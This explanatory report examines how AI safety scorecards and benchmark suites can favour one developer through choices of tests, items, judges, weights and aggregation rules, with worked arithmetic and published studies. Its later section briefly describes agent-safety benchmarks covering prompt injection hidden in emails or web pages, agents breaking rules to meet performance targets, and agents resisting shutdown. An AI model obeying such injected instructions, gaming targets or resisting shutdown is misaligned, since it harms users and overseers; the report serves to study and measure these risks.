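# Selection bias in the test suites and scorecards that compare AI developers on safety

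## What a safety comparison between AI developers consists of

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison of AI developers that gives them scores, grades or ranks. Campaign groups, government bodies, companies and university teams produce these scorecards, usually to help customers, journalists and lawmakers judge which developers take more care or whose models do less harm. Raters, the people or organizations that choose the tests and publish the comparison, cannot test everything, so they have to decide which companies to include, which tests to use and how to combine the results. Different choices could widen, shrink or reverse the difference between two developers.

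A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its July edition. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the grades, Meta's rise to fourth place and xAI's fall to seventh. The grades and ranks that news readers see depend on at least seven decisions.

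### The chain of choices

Raters disagree about what safety means. The Institute used 37 indicators, which cover test results but also whistleblowing policies, military contracts and whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), defined safety much more narrowly, as refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company deliberately left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, reasoning that the right response in those areas depends on judgment or context. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, also measures censorship. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking censors heavily in Chinese but fairly little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

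How a safety comparison is defined can decide its result. The Institute gave xAI an F, but xAI's Grok 4.7 High model ranks third in the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, a security vendor. The Institute also gave DeepSeek an F, but DeepSeek's V3.2 model has a B in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, on an academic index that starts from the requirements of the EU AI Act. These results do not contradict each other, because the Institute graded companies and the other two raters scored particular models. However, a reader could take any of them as showing whether a developer is safe.

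(Often nobody chooses the definition at all. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% cover only predefined, known risks, so a rater who assembles existing tests takes on that emphasis by default.)

The rater next needs a list of companies to compare. The Institute started from a public leaderboard of model capability as it stood on 11 April 2026, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, came last and might not have been ranked without the regional rule. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time but was kept in as an exception, and its V4 model came out after the cut-off. The choice of model versions matters too. When CAISI tested DeepSeek in 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss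 and Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Any comparison of China and the United States based on that result therefore rests on one Chinese company and two American ones.

The rater then picks benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and the benchmarks in one comparison make up its suite. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. On the harmful prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 66.29, where lower is better. Claude did worse on the harmless prompts, scoring 21.8 for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, while Gemini scored 1.4. Both models are old by now, but their scores show that which one ranks higher can depend on whether a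 suite tests harmful or harmless prompts.

Each benchmark has its own mix of items, which most readers never see. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gives the make-up of HarmBench, a common test of whether models comply with harmful requests: 100 of its 400 items concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that complies with every copyright request therefore loses 25 points out of 100, while one that complies with every chemical or biological request loses 14. Raters may also cut a benchmark down to a subset of items to make testing cheaper. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which proposes a method for doing so, warns that someone who picks the method's settings after the fact could arrive at a subset that systematically favours one model. It recommends fixing and disclosing the settings before testing any model.

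The same items can still give different scores under different settings, of which three matter most:

- **The system prompt**, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue entry for a short test of severe harms, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard runs the test with no system prompt, whereas the test's creators tried each model under two system-prompt conditions.
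- **Filters**, separate programs that block requests or answers. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) on local machines without safety classifiers. There is a reason for this, because a determined attacker can download the weights and leave the filter off. It also means that a closed developer's filter can count in its favour and an open developer's cannot. Mistral made a related complaint about the Institute's index, telling Axios that the approach penalises open models, to which business users can add their own controls.
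- **The judge model**, a language model that scores another model's answers. Zhang kept one judge and changed only its instructions. With one version the judge marked 7.9% of GLM-5's answers as harmful and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With another version the figures were 15.0% and 16.8%, so the two models changed places. (The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself.)

Sometimes the settings differ so much that only the benchmark's name stays the same. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* entry records that HELM sends each harmful request directly and scores the responses with its own classifier, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge.

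Someone then has to turn the results into a grade. The Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic an average of 2.66 and xAI an average of 0.65. On the usual American scale, a B- is worth 2.7 and a D- 0.7, and the Institute rounded down, to a C+ and an F. Rounding the same scores to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- and left Mistral as the only company with an F.

Weights have a similar effect on a composite score, the single number a rater makes by weighting and adding several results. Take the *FORTRESS* figures again and give the risk score a weight *w* and the over-refusal score the rest. The two models tie where

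14.09*w* + 21.8(1 − *w*) = 66.29*w* + 1.4(1 − *w*),

which is at *w* ≈ 0.28. Claude wins if risk carries more than 28% of the total, and Gemini wins if it carries less. Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests the larger weight and cites the gravity of the harms as its reason. That is a defensible view about what matters, but no test result could have supplied it.

The last part of a comparison is the decision about what to publish. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much its seven reviewers disagreed. A rater can also run several tests and release only some of the results, which is called selective reporting. The rater may not control what gets published. Unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said that Trump administration officials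 told CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments. Even when a rater publishes everything, news coverage can misreport the results. An agency story that NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in the Institute's ranking, but the Institute had ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

### What selection bias is

Call the difference between two developers' scores on a given suite the measured gap. Suppose a rater claims that developer A's models refuse harmful requests more reliably than developer B's. The claim is about a large set of tests, *T*, any of which would be a fair test of it. The rater ran only a smaller suite, *S*. Selection bias is the systematic difference between the two gaps:

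selection bias = (A's score − B's score on *S*) − (A's score − B's score on *T*)

A positive value means that the choice of tests favoured A. If the rater picks unusually hard tests and both developers lose ten points, the bias is zero, because the gap between them has not changed. The bias also depends on the claim. Artificial Analysis' five evaluations might be a fair sample of how models handle requests for help with extreme harms, but a poor sample of what a buyer worried about privacy means by "safety". Nobody has run all of *T*, so the bias can't be looked up.

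Random error, unlike selection bias, varies from one run to the next and shrinks with repetition. NIST reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got to step 17, on average, of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 steps for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3's average comes from only ten attempts, and a hundred would make it more precise. But more attempts would not show whether attacking this network is a good stand-in for the other dangerous things a model might do, which is where selection bias would arise.

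Contamination means that test items have leaked into a model's training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from a programming-contest website. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. A contaminated score is wrong even for the items in the test, however well the rater chose them. One defence is to keep items secret, and Scale Labs, which runs the *FORTRESS* leaderboard, holds back a private set of prompts for this reason.

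A developer can also train a model for a known test without seeing its items, by using similar ones. The score then rises faster than the quality the test was meant to measure. It is unclear how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this effect by estimating models' abilities separately from benchmarks that developers had optimised for and benchmarks that they had not, and found no statistically significant difference between the two estimates. The paper studied general capability, though, and safety tests could behave differently.

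Contamination and training to the test change a developer's score on a given item, while selection changes which items count. These problems can occur together. A rater who uses only famous public benchmarks has selected those that are most likely to have leaked and that developers have had most reason to train for.

### Who the raters are and what they want

Selection bias, by definition, does not require a motive. A rater can sincerely believe a scorecard is accurate and still have chosen tests that favour one developer. Most raters also have some interest that could affect which tests they choose.

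Campaign groups want to change policy or corporate conduct, and some say so openly. The Future of Life Institute states that its index should create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Grading plans for existential risk fits that aim, though a software buyer might skip the subject. Axios pointed out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These aims and concerns help explain why existential risk accounts for a sixth of the overall grade, but they don't make the grades wrong.

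A public leaderboard is good advertising for companies that sell testing, data or security products, and their test suites tend to cover what customers worry about. Artificial Analysis began with the harms that its industry partners named as most pressing. The partners behind its accompanying list of risks include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also release models.

A government body's interest is usually national. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI". A later disagreement, over capability rather than safety, illustrates how much the choice of test suite can matter. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's benchmarks showed Chinese models falling further behind American ones, while Artificial Analysis' index showed a roughly constant gap. Both results could be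 accurate for the tests used.

Developers who test their own models have sales and reputation at stake, and a developer who tests a rival's model stands to gain if that model does badly. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier research on how companies use benchmark results as marketing. That point concerns capability tests, but a safety score can also help sell a product.

Academic teams have less commercial interest in the results, but they need publishable findings from tests they can obtain and run, and this can skew a suite even when the team has no agenda. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) had to drop three candidate safety benchmarks because they came without a licence. Two of the three measure bias in language models, so the missing licences unintentionally reduced the suite's coverage of that harm.

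A rater's interest in the result is a reason to look harder at certain choices, but it cannot settle whether a measured gap reflects a real difference between developers or the selection of tests and scoring rules. Some gaps persist when the method changes. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3 had the most harmful answers under all 12 versions of the judge's instructions, although models in the middle of the table changed places. Other gaps may depend entirely on a rounding rule or on which harms the scorecard covers.

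## How the choice of tests changes a measured gap: the arithmetic

Arithmetic largely determines how much the choice of tests can change a measured gap, and a reader can do most of that arithmetic before anyone tests a model.

### A composite gap is a weighted sum

Suppose a rater scores developers A and B on *n* benchmarks, from 0 to 100 with higher meaning safer, and takes a weighted average. Write *g*₁ for A's score minus B's score on the first benchmark, *g*₂ for the second, and so on. The composite gap is

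*G* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

where the weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to one. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) writes a model's overall result in the same form, as a weighted sum of its expected losses on the separate tasks, and treats the weights as something users may request from a permitted family. Subtracting one model's sum from another's gives the formula above.

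Leaving a benchmark out of an average sets its weight to zero and divides that weight among the rest. If a rater averages only five of twenty benchmarks, each of the five counts for 20% of the score instead of 5%, and the other fifteen count for nothing. A rater who published those twenty weights would have to explain them, but a list of five benchmarks looks like an ordinary suite.

*G* always lies between the smallest and the largest of the separate gaps, and a rater who is free to choose the weights can put it anywhere in that range. No choice of weights will put B ahead if A leads on every benchmark, but if B leads on even one, a rater can put B ahead by using only that benchmark.

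When the claim gives every test equal weight, selection bias has a compact form. Let *s* be 1 for each benchmark the rater keeps and 0 for each one dropped, and let *p* be the share kept. Then

selection bias = Cov(*s*, *g*) / *p*

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Any tendency to keep the tests on which A does well produces a bias towards A. Leaving out unlicensed benchmarks, for example, causes no bias on average if licensing has nothing to do with the gaps, but it does cause one if those benchmarks mostly cover a harm that B handles better.

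Equal weights can also skew an average when some of the benchmarks are near-duplicates. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined results for 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averages six capability benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, order the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Whatever those two both measure therefore gets a third of the total weight, while each of the other four benchmarks gets a sixth. Similarly, an equally weighted safety suite with two similar jailbreak tests and one privacy test would give jailbreak resistance twice the weight of privacy.

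### The best five of twenty

Suppose twenty benchmarks all bear on the same claim about A and B. The gaps between A's and B's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 points in A's favour and a standard deviation of 8, so B leads on about eight of the twenty.

A rater who favours A runs all twenty and publishes the five with the largest gaps in A's favour. The top five of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution average about 1.21, so the expected gap on the published suite is 2 + 1.21 × 8, or about 11.7 points. A rater who favours B publishes the five least favourable to A, where the expected gap is 2 − 1.21 × 8, or about −7.7 points. Both raters use real benchmarks, run them properly and report the scores correctly.

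Five benchmarks chosen at random would also give an unreliable answer. Their average gap has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so B would come out ahead in roughly 29% of such suites. But random selection doesn't systematically favor either developer, and it would produce a gap as large as 11.7 points only about once in 300 tries.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the same effect with real data. They ranked thirteen forecasting methods by their error on subsets of thirteen datasets and counted how many methods could finish first on at least one subset. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could finish first and 77% could finish in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The study shows what an author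 could claim by searching for the right subset, but it did not measure how often authors do so.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the paper that accompanies a widely used collection of datasets, demonstrates a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every time series and then applies the standard baseline. This is a bad idea on the full archive, but it clearly beats the baseline on twenty datasets picked for the purpose. An outsider who saw only those twenty could not tell whether someone had chosen them before or after seeing the results.

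Whether tests are chosen before the results are seen matters more than how many are chosen. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) cut a collection of 112 time-series datasets down to five, using only features of the datasets and never the models' results. The ranking from its best selection method had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112, so a few tests can stand in for many if they are chosen without looking at the results. On recommender systems, its methods did little better than picking at random.

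### What a rerun can detect

Rerunning the tests is a natural check on a suspicious result. Whether that helps depends on why the gaps differ between benchmarks.

Some of the variation is real. For example, developer A may have trained its models carefully on weapons questions, and B on self-harm. The rest is noise, since models give different answers on different runs and judge models mark inconsistently. Suppose the real differences between tests have a standard deviation of 6 points. Variances add, so the noise has a variance of 8² − 6² = 28 and a standard deviation of about 5.3 points.

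The five benchmarks with the largest measured gaps got there partly because A does better on them and partly because A was lucky that day. A second run keeps the first part and draws the luck afresh. The share of the excess that survives is the real share of the variance:

expected gap on a rerun = 2 + (36/64) × (11.7 − 2) ≈ 7.5

The gap falls from 11.7 to 7.5, still nearly four times the true average of 2. For the rater who favoured B, the gap would move from −7.7 to about −3.5, so B would still lead. The table gives the expected values for suites of other sizes, where positive numbers mean that A leads.

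| Benchmarks kept, of 20 | Chosen to favour A | Same suite, rerun | Chosen to favour B | Same suite, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.7 | 7.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 5.5 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 3.8 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The choice of which five benchmarks to leave out can more than double A's lead or put B ahead, even though a suite of fifteen looks thorough.

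Rerunning the chosen tests therefore reveals only the part of the inflated gap that came from noise. If all the variation were noise, a rerun would bring the gap back to 2 points, and if none of it were, the rerun would reproduce the published figure exactly. Suppose the rater repeats every test until the noise disappears, and then chooses the best five. The expected gap on those five is 2 + 1.21 × 6, or about 9.3 points. This is smaller than the gap the rater would get by choosing from noisy results, but it stays at 9.3 when somebody else reruns the tests.

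(What counts as noise depends on what the second run changes. Sending the same items to the same models redraws only the randomness in the answers and the marking. Writing fresh items to the same design also redraws the luck of which items the benchmark happened to contain.)

A journalist who reran the five published tests and got a gap of 7.5 could fairly report that the result had been replicated. On the fifteen tests that the rater left out, the expected gap is only about 0.2.

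### Choosing items within one benchmark

The same thing can happen inside a single benchmark. Suppose it has 1,000 harmful requests, and a model fails a request by complying. A's model alone fails 40, B's model alone fails 30, both fail 20, and both pass the other 910. A's failure rate is 6% and B's is 5%, so the full gap is 1 percentage point against A.

Only the items on which the two models differ affect who is ahead:

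gap against A = (items only A fails − items only B fails) / items in the set

Cutting the benchmark to 100 items can change the gap, depending on which items are kept. If the subset contains all 40 items that only A fails and 60 that both pass, A fails 40% of the items and B fails none, a gap of 40 points against A. If it contains all 30 items that only B fails and 70 that both pass, the gap is 30 points against B. If it contains 30 items that only A fails, 30 that only B fails and 40 that both pass, there is no gap. A random subset of 100 would typically give a gap within about 2.5 points of the true value, so neither of the first two subsets could plausibly arise by chance.

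Items that every model passes or every model fails don't affect the difference in failures but still count toward the total, so they shrink the gap without changing the order. Adding another 1,000 requests that both models refuse, such as crude ones that no current model would comply with, cuts the gap from 1 point to half a point. Removing the 910 shared passes from the original benchmark raises it to about 11 points, since A fails 60 of the remaining 90 items and B fails 50. Both figures are correct, but adding easy items favors the developer that is behind, and removing them favors the one that is ahead.

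The ratio of failure rates doesn't change when a benchmark is padded with items that both A and B pass. A still fails 1.2 times as often as B, however many are added. Adding items that both fail pushes the ratio toward 1. With 1,000 of them added, A fails 1,060 items and B fails 1,050, so the two look practically the same.

### Items collected because one model failed them

A common way of building hard tests can have the same effect as choosing test items because one developer's model fails them, which few raters would do openly. A team attacks a model, keeps the attacks that work, and publishes them as a benchmark. If the model belongs to one of the developers being compared, that developer starts at a disadvantage.

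In the previous example, if the team collects the items that A's model failed, it gets 60 items, of which B's model fails 20, so A's model scores 0% and B's scores 67%. If it collects the items that B's model failed, it gets 50, on which B's model scores 0% and A's scores 60%. The two models are 1 point apart on the full benchmark, but each trails by at least 60 points on the items collected against it. On a rerun, A's model would probably pass a few of its 60 items, because it failed those by chance the first time, but the set would still over-represent its real weaknesses. The set also affects other developers to the extent that their models share those weaknesses, which seems most likely for models built on the same base.

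Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on 18 older language models and four English-language datasets. They used a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which trains many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and removes the items the classifiers usually get right. The remaining items are hard for that model (the "adversary"). They then compared each model's rank on the full dataset with its rank on the set filtered against its own base model. No model rose in rank, and nearly all fell, most by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

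The filtered items were also harder for all the models, which is an advantage of the method. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, and none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest adversary. But nearly all of them then scored between about 35% and 45%, so different results on a few items could move a model several places in the ranking, and the order changed with the choice of adversary. The remaining items were also the ones human annotators had disagreed about most.

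Writing items by hand to fool a model seems to produce a similar bias, though Phang and colleagues had less evidence for this. In one such dataset, the target model scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it. Using several adversaries from different developers could spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would cost more.

### Scales and weights

Before averaging benchmark results, a rater has to choose a scale for them. The simplest option is to use raw rates. Another is min-max scaling, which gives the best developer on each benchmark a 1, the worst a 0 and the others a value in proportion. A third is the standard score, which is the number of standard deviations a developer is above or below the average. Each choice also sets the benchmarks' weights, because dividing a benchmark's scores by their range or standard deviation is the same as dividing its weight by that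 number.

Here is a made-up comparison of four developers on two tests.

| Developer | Test 1 | Test 2 | Raw average | Min-max average, A to C only | Min-max average, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 94 | 92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 80 | 98 | 89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| C | 70 | 88 | 79 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| D | 30 | 90 | 60 | – | 0.10 |

With only the first three developers on the list, A leads on either scale. Adding D, which is worse than both A and B on both tests, does not change the raw averages of A and B but puts B ahead after min-max scaling. D's score of 30 triples the range on Test 1, so A's ten-point lead there counts a third as much as before. The order of A and B also reverses under standard scores. A rater who rescales can therefore change the order of the leading companies by deciding whether to include a weak one.

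Averaging raw rates avoids that problem, but the test with the widest spread dominates the average, whether or not it is the most important. In the table, Test 1 spreads the developers over 60 points and Test 2 over only 10, so ranking all four by their raw averages gives the same order as Test 1 alone. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) makes this point about multi-task benchmarks in general, and adds that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than progress on hard ones even when the scales are alike.

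They also showed that a test can lose influence without leaving the suite. Replacing some of a test's answer labels with random ones pulls every model's expected score towards the same guessing level. The order of the models on that test stays the same, but the differences between them shrink, so the test counts for less in the average. If all the labels are random, the effect is the same as deleting the test. A badly marked safety benchmark could lose weight this way without anyone intending it.

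To test how much the weights matter, Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models reached first place at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the top model still changed 12% of the time. The model that usually leads, under equal weights, came 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

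Sha and Zhao also ranked the models on every subset of four of the six benchmarks. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), ranged from 0.764 to 0.943 between the subset rankings and the full ranking. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights does. That may be right, but they judged the weights by how often the leader changed and the subsets by tau, and those two measures are hard to compare. Dropping a benchmark is also an extreme choice of weights, since it sets that benchmark's weight to zero in the gap formula.

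No weighting does justice to two tests that pull in opposite directions. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have a correlation of *ρ*, the best any positively weighted composite can do is to correlate with both of them at

√((1 + *ρ*)/2)

If two benchmarks have a correlation of −0.64, each has a correlation of 0.42 with the average of their standardized scores. This matters to safety raters because a model that refuses more harmful requests may well refuse more harmless ones too. If that holds across the developers on a list, a score that combines the two kinds of refusal will be a poor guide to either.

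### Why no aggregation rule removes the problem

A rater might try to avoid the problem with scales by using only the order of the models on each test. Zhang and Hardt call benchmarks that do this ordinal, and those that average scores cardinal. A common ordinal rule is the win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen test.

Ordinal rules run into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about elections. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates. No ordinal rule can meet all four of these conditions:

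- **Non-dictatorship**: no single test settles the order of every pair of models, whatever the other tests show.
- **Pareto efficiency**: if every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives**: the order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, and not on which other models are in the comparison.
- **Universality**: there are at least three tests and three models, and the rule works for every possible pattern of rankings.

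The win rate meets the first two and breaks the third. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests rank three models. Four tests give the order A, B, C, three give B, C, A, and two give C, A, B. Each test contains three head-to-head comparisons. A wins ten of the 27 in all, B wins ten and C wins seven, so A and B tie for first place. Then a fourth model, D, arrives. It loses to B on all nine tests but beats A on three of them. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, and B is the sole winner, although nothing about A or B has changed. (The paper prints 17 wins for A, apparently a slip, which makes no difference to the order.)

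This also happens with real leaderboards. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven ordinal benchmarks and searched for weaker models that would change the order if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking.

The theorem concerns the list of models and does not directly cover a rater who leaves out tests. A much simpler argument shows that leaving out tests can reverse a ranking. Suppose that A beats B on some tests and B beats A on others. A rater can build one suite entirely from the first group and another entirely from the second. Any rule that meets the Pareto condition must put A ahead on the first suite and B ahead on the second, whether it uses averages, medians, ranks or votes. A rule could avoid this reversal only by departing from the unanimous result of the tests in a suite, which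 nobody would want.

Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of raw scores, as Zhang and Hardt point out. Adding a company to the list does not change A's or B's raw average. Raw averages still depend on the choice of tests, however, as the twenty-benchmark example shows. The theorem also does not establish how often a good method goes wrong on the patterns of results that occur, only that no method is perfect for every possible pattern.

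*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last gap. It argues that it is unreasonable to require universality of benchmarks, because real measures don't produce every conceivable pattern. The paper studies pairwise majority, a rule that puts A above B if more measures favour A than favour B. This rule can produce a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper proves that if no two measures disagree about more than one pair of models, cycles cannot occur and Arrow's other conditions hold. It proves similar results for two looser kinds of structure, given an odd number of measures. On a large knowledge benchmark, three accuracy measures never produced a cycle, but one accuracy measure combined with two efficiency measures gave a consistent ranking only 81% of the time.

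Some scoring rules are also harder to exploit than others. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on for its model to rank first. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, the median model needed 22 tasks under the win rate and 13 under the plain average. The study concerns developers who raise their own scores, and the same ordering may not hold for raters who choose the tests. Still, the choice of rule involves a tradeoff, because the win rate resists training to the test better than an average does, while a company's average raw score doesn't change when other companies are added or removed.

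### When selection does little harm

The size of the possible bias depends on how much the gaps vary between tests. In the twenty-benchmark example, the best five exceed the average by 1.21 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 1 point instead of 8, the most favourable five would show an expected gap of 3.2 points and the least favourable 0.8. A would be ahead in both cases, so a biased rater could do little to change the comparison.

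So selection does little harm to a ranking when the benchmarks rank the developers in the same way. Zhang and Hardt's experiments support this. They measured agreement among the tests in seven benchmark suites and used their random-label method to search for the reweighting that would change each overall ranking most. Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For the language-understanding suite GLUE, W was 0.84 after converting from their reversed scale, and the worst reweighting they found switched the order of 11% of all pairs of models. For the top 100 models on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, W was 0.18 and the worst reweighting switched 54% of pairs. When every test had to count for at least half as much as any other, reweighting still switched 13% of pairs on that leaderboard.

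Even when every test ranks two developers in the same order, the choice of tests can change the size of the gap. If A beats B by 1 point on half of the tests and by 20 points on the other half, every suite puts A first, but a rater can make the average lead as small as 1 point or as large as 20 by choosing which tests to include. A rater can also get agreement easily by using tests that are nearly copies of one another. Zhang and Hardt include an artificial benchmark that repeats a single task 100 times, which is perfectly stable but measures only one thing. Twenty safety tests that all ask for help with explosives might agree completely and still be a biased sample of what a reader means by safety.

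Finally, agreement between tests depends on which models are compared. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, largely because bigger models tend to do better at both. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Safety tests that agree across hundreds of good and bad models may therefore still disagree about the few leading developers on a scorecard.

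## Experiments that vary the benchmarks, items and judges

Arithmetic shows how far the choice of tests could move the gap between two developers' scores, and researchers can measure the actual effect by keeping the models the same and changing the test. Some of these experiments concern safety. Others concern general capability or forecasting, where the same problem comes up.

### Twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks

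An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks for the safety of agents, then compared twelve models on four of them to see whether the rankings agreed. The four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk:

- In AgentHarm, the user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as committing fraud. The team used 50 of its tasks, and GPT-5.4 judged the results.
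- AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The team took 50 cases from each of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces, and 50 cases in all from InjecAgent.
- ODCV-Bench has no attacker. It gives the agent a performance target and checks whether the agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet it. The team took these scores from the benchmark's own released results, in which a panel of four judge models marked each run.

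The table gives the percentage of unsafe results, so lower is better.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as printed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
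| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench and among the safest on AgentHarm, but ties for last on AgentDojo. Across the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues found a Kendall's W of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They concluded that the four rankings are essentially unrelated.

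That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, and with eleven models W has to reach about 0.46 before *p* falls below 0.05, so the test could miss moderate agreement between the benchmarks. InjecAgent also contributes almost nothing, because ten of the eleven models scored zero on it. The team had already switched to InjecAgent's harder setting because most models scored close to zero on the ordinary one.

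The individual scores have problems too. With only 50 AgentHarm tasks per model, a score of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 16%, so much of the ranking below Grok could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 judged AgentHarm and also tied for the best score on it. In one of the five AgentDojo workspaces, only five models completed the tests, so the averages may not cover the same tests for every model. Li and Fung also helped create ODCV-Bench, although the panel of judges leaves them less room to influence the scores.

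We should expect these benchmarks to disagree somewhat because they test different skills, such as refusing a user who asks for help with fraud, noticing a hidden instruction in an email, and not falsifying a figure to meet a target. They also differ in design. For example, ODCV-Bench lets the agent run commands on a computer, while the other three restrict it to a fixed set of tools.

Benchmarks drawn at random from the catalogue of 40 would cover these risks unevenly. Thirteen of the benchmarks put the danger in the agent's surroundings, as prompt injection does, and only four have the user ask for something harmful. Six test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. Twenty-four measure safety but not whether the agent does its job, so an agent that refused everything would do well on them.

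### A column that may run the wrong way

The AgentDojo scores need checking before anyone relies on this study. Taken literally, they mean that every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, and that 40% of attacks succeeded against even the safest model.

Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo in Inspect, a testing framework, and calculated the attack success rate (the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants) as 1 minus a "security" score. This is correct if the security score is 1 when the agent resists. If it is 1 when the attack works, the reported rate is the share of attacks that failed.

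The documentation is unclear about whether a security score of 1 is good or bad. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, which suggests that 1 is good, but then describes it in brackets as the attack success rate, which suggests the opposite.

Other published results make the printed column hard to believe:

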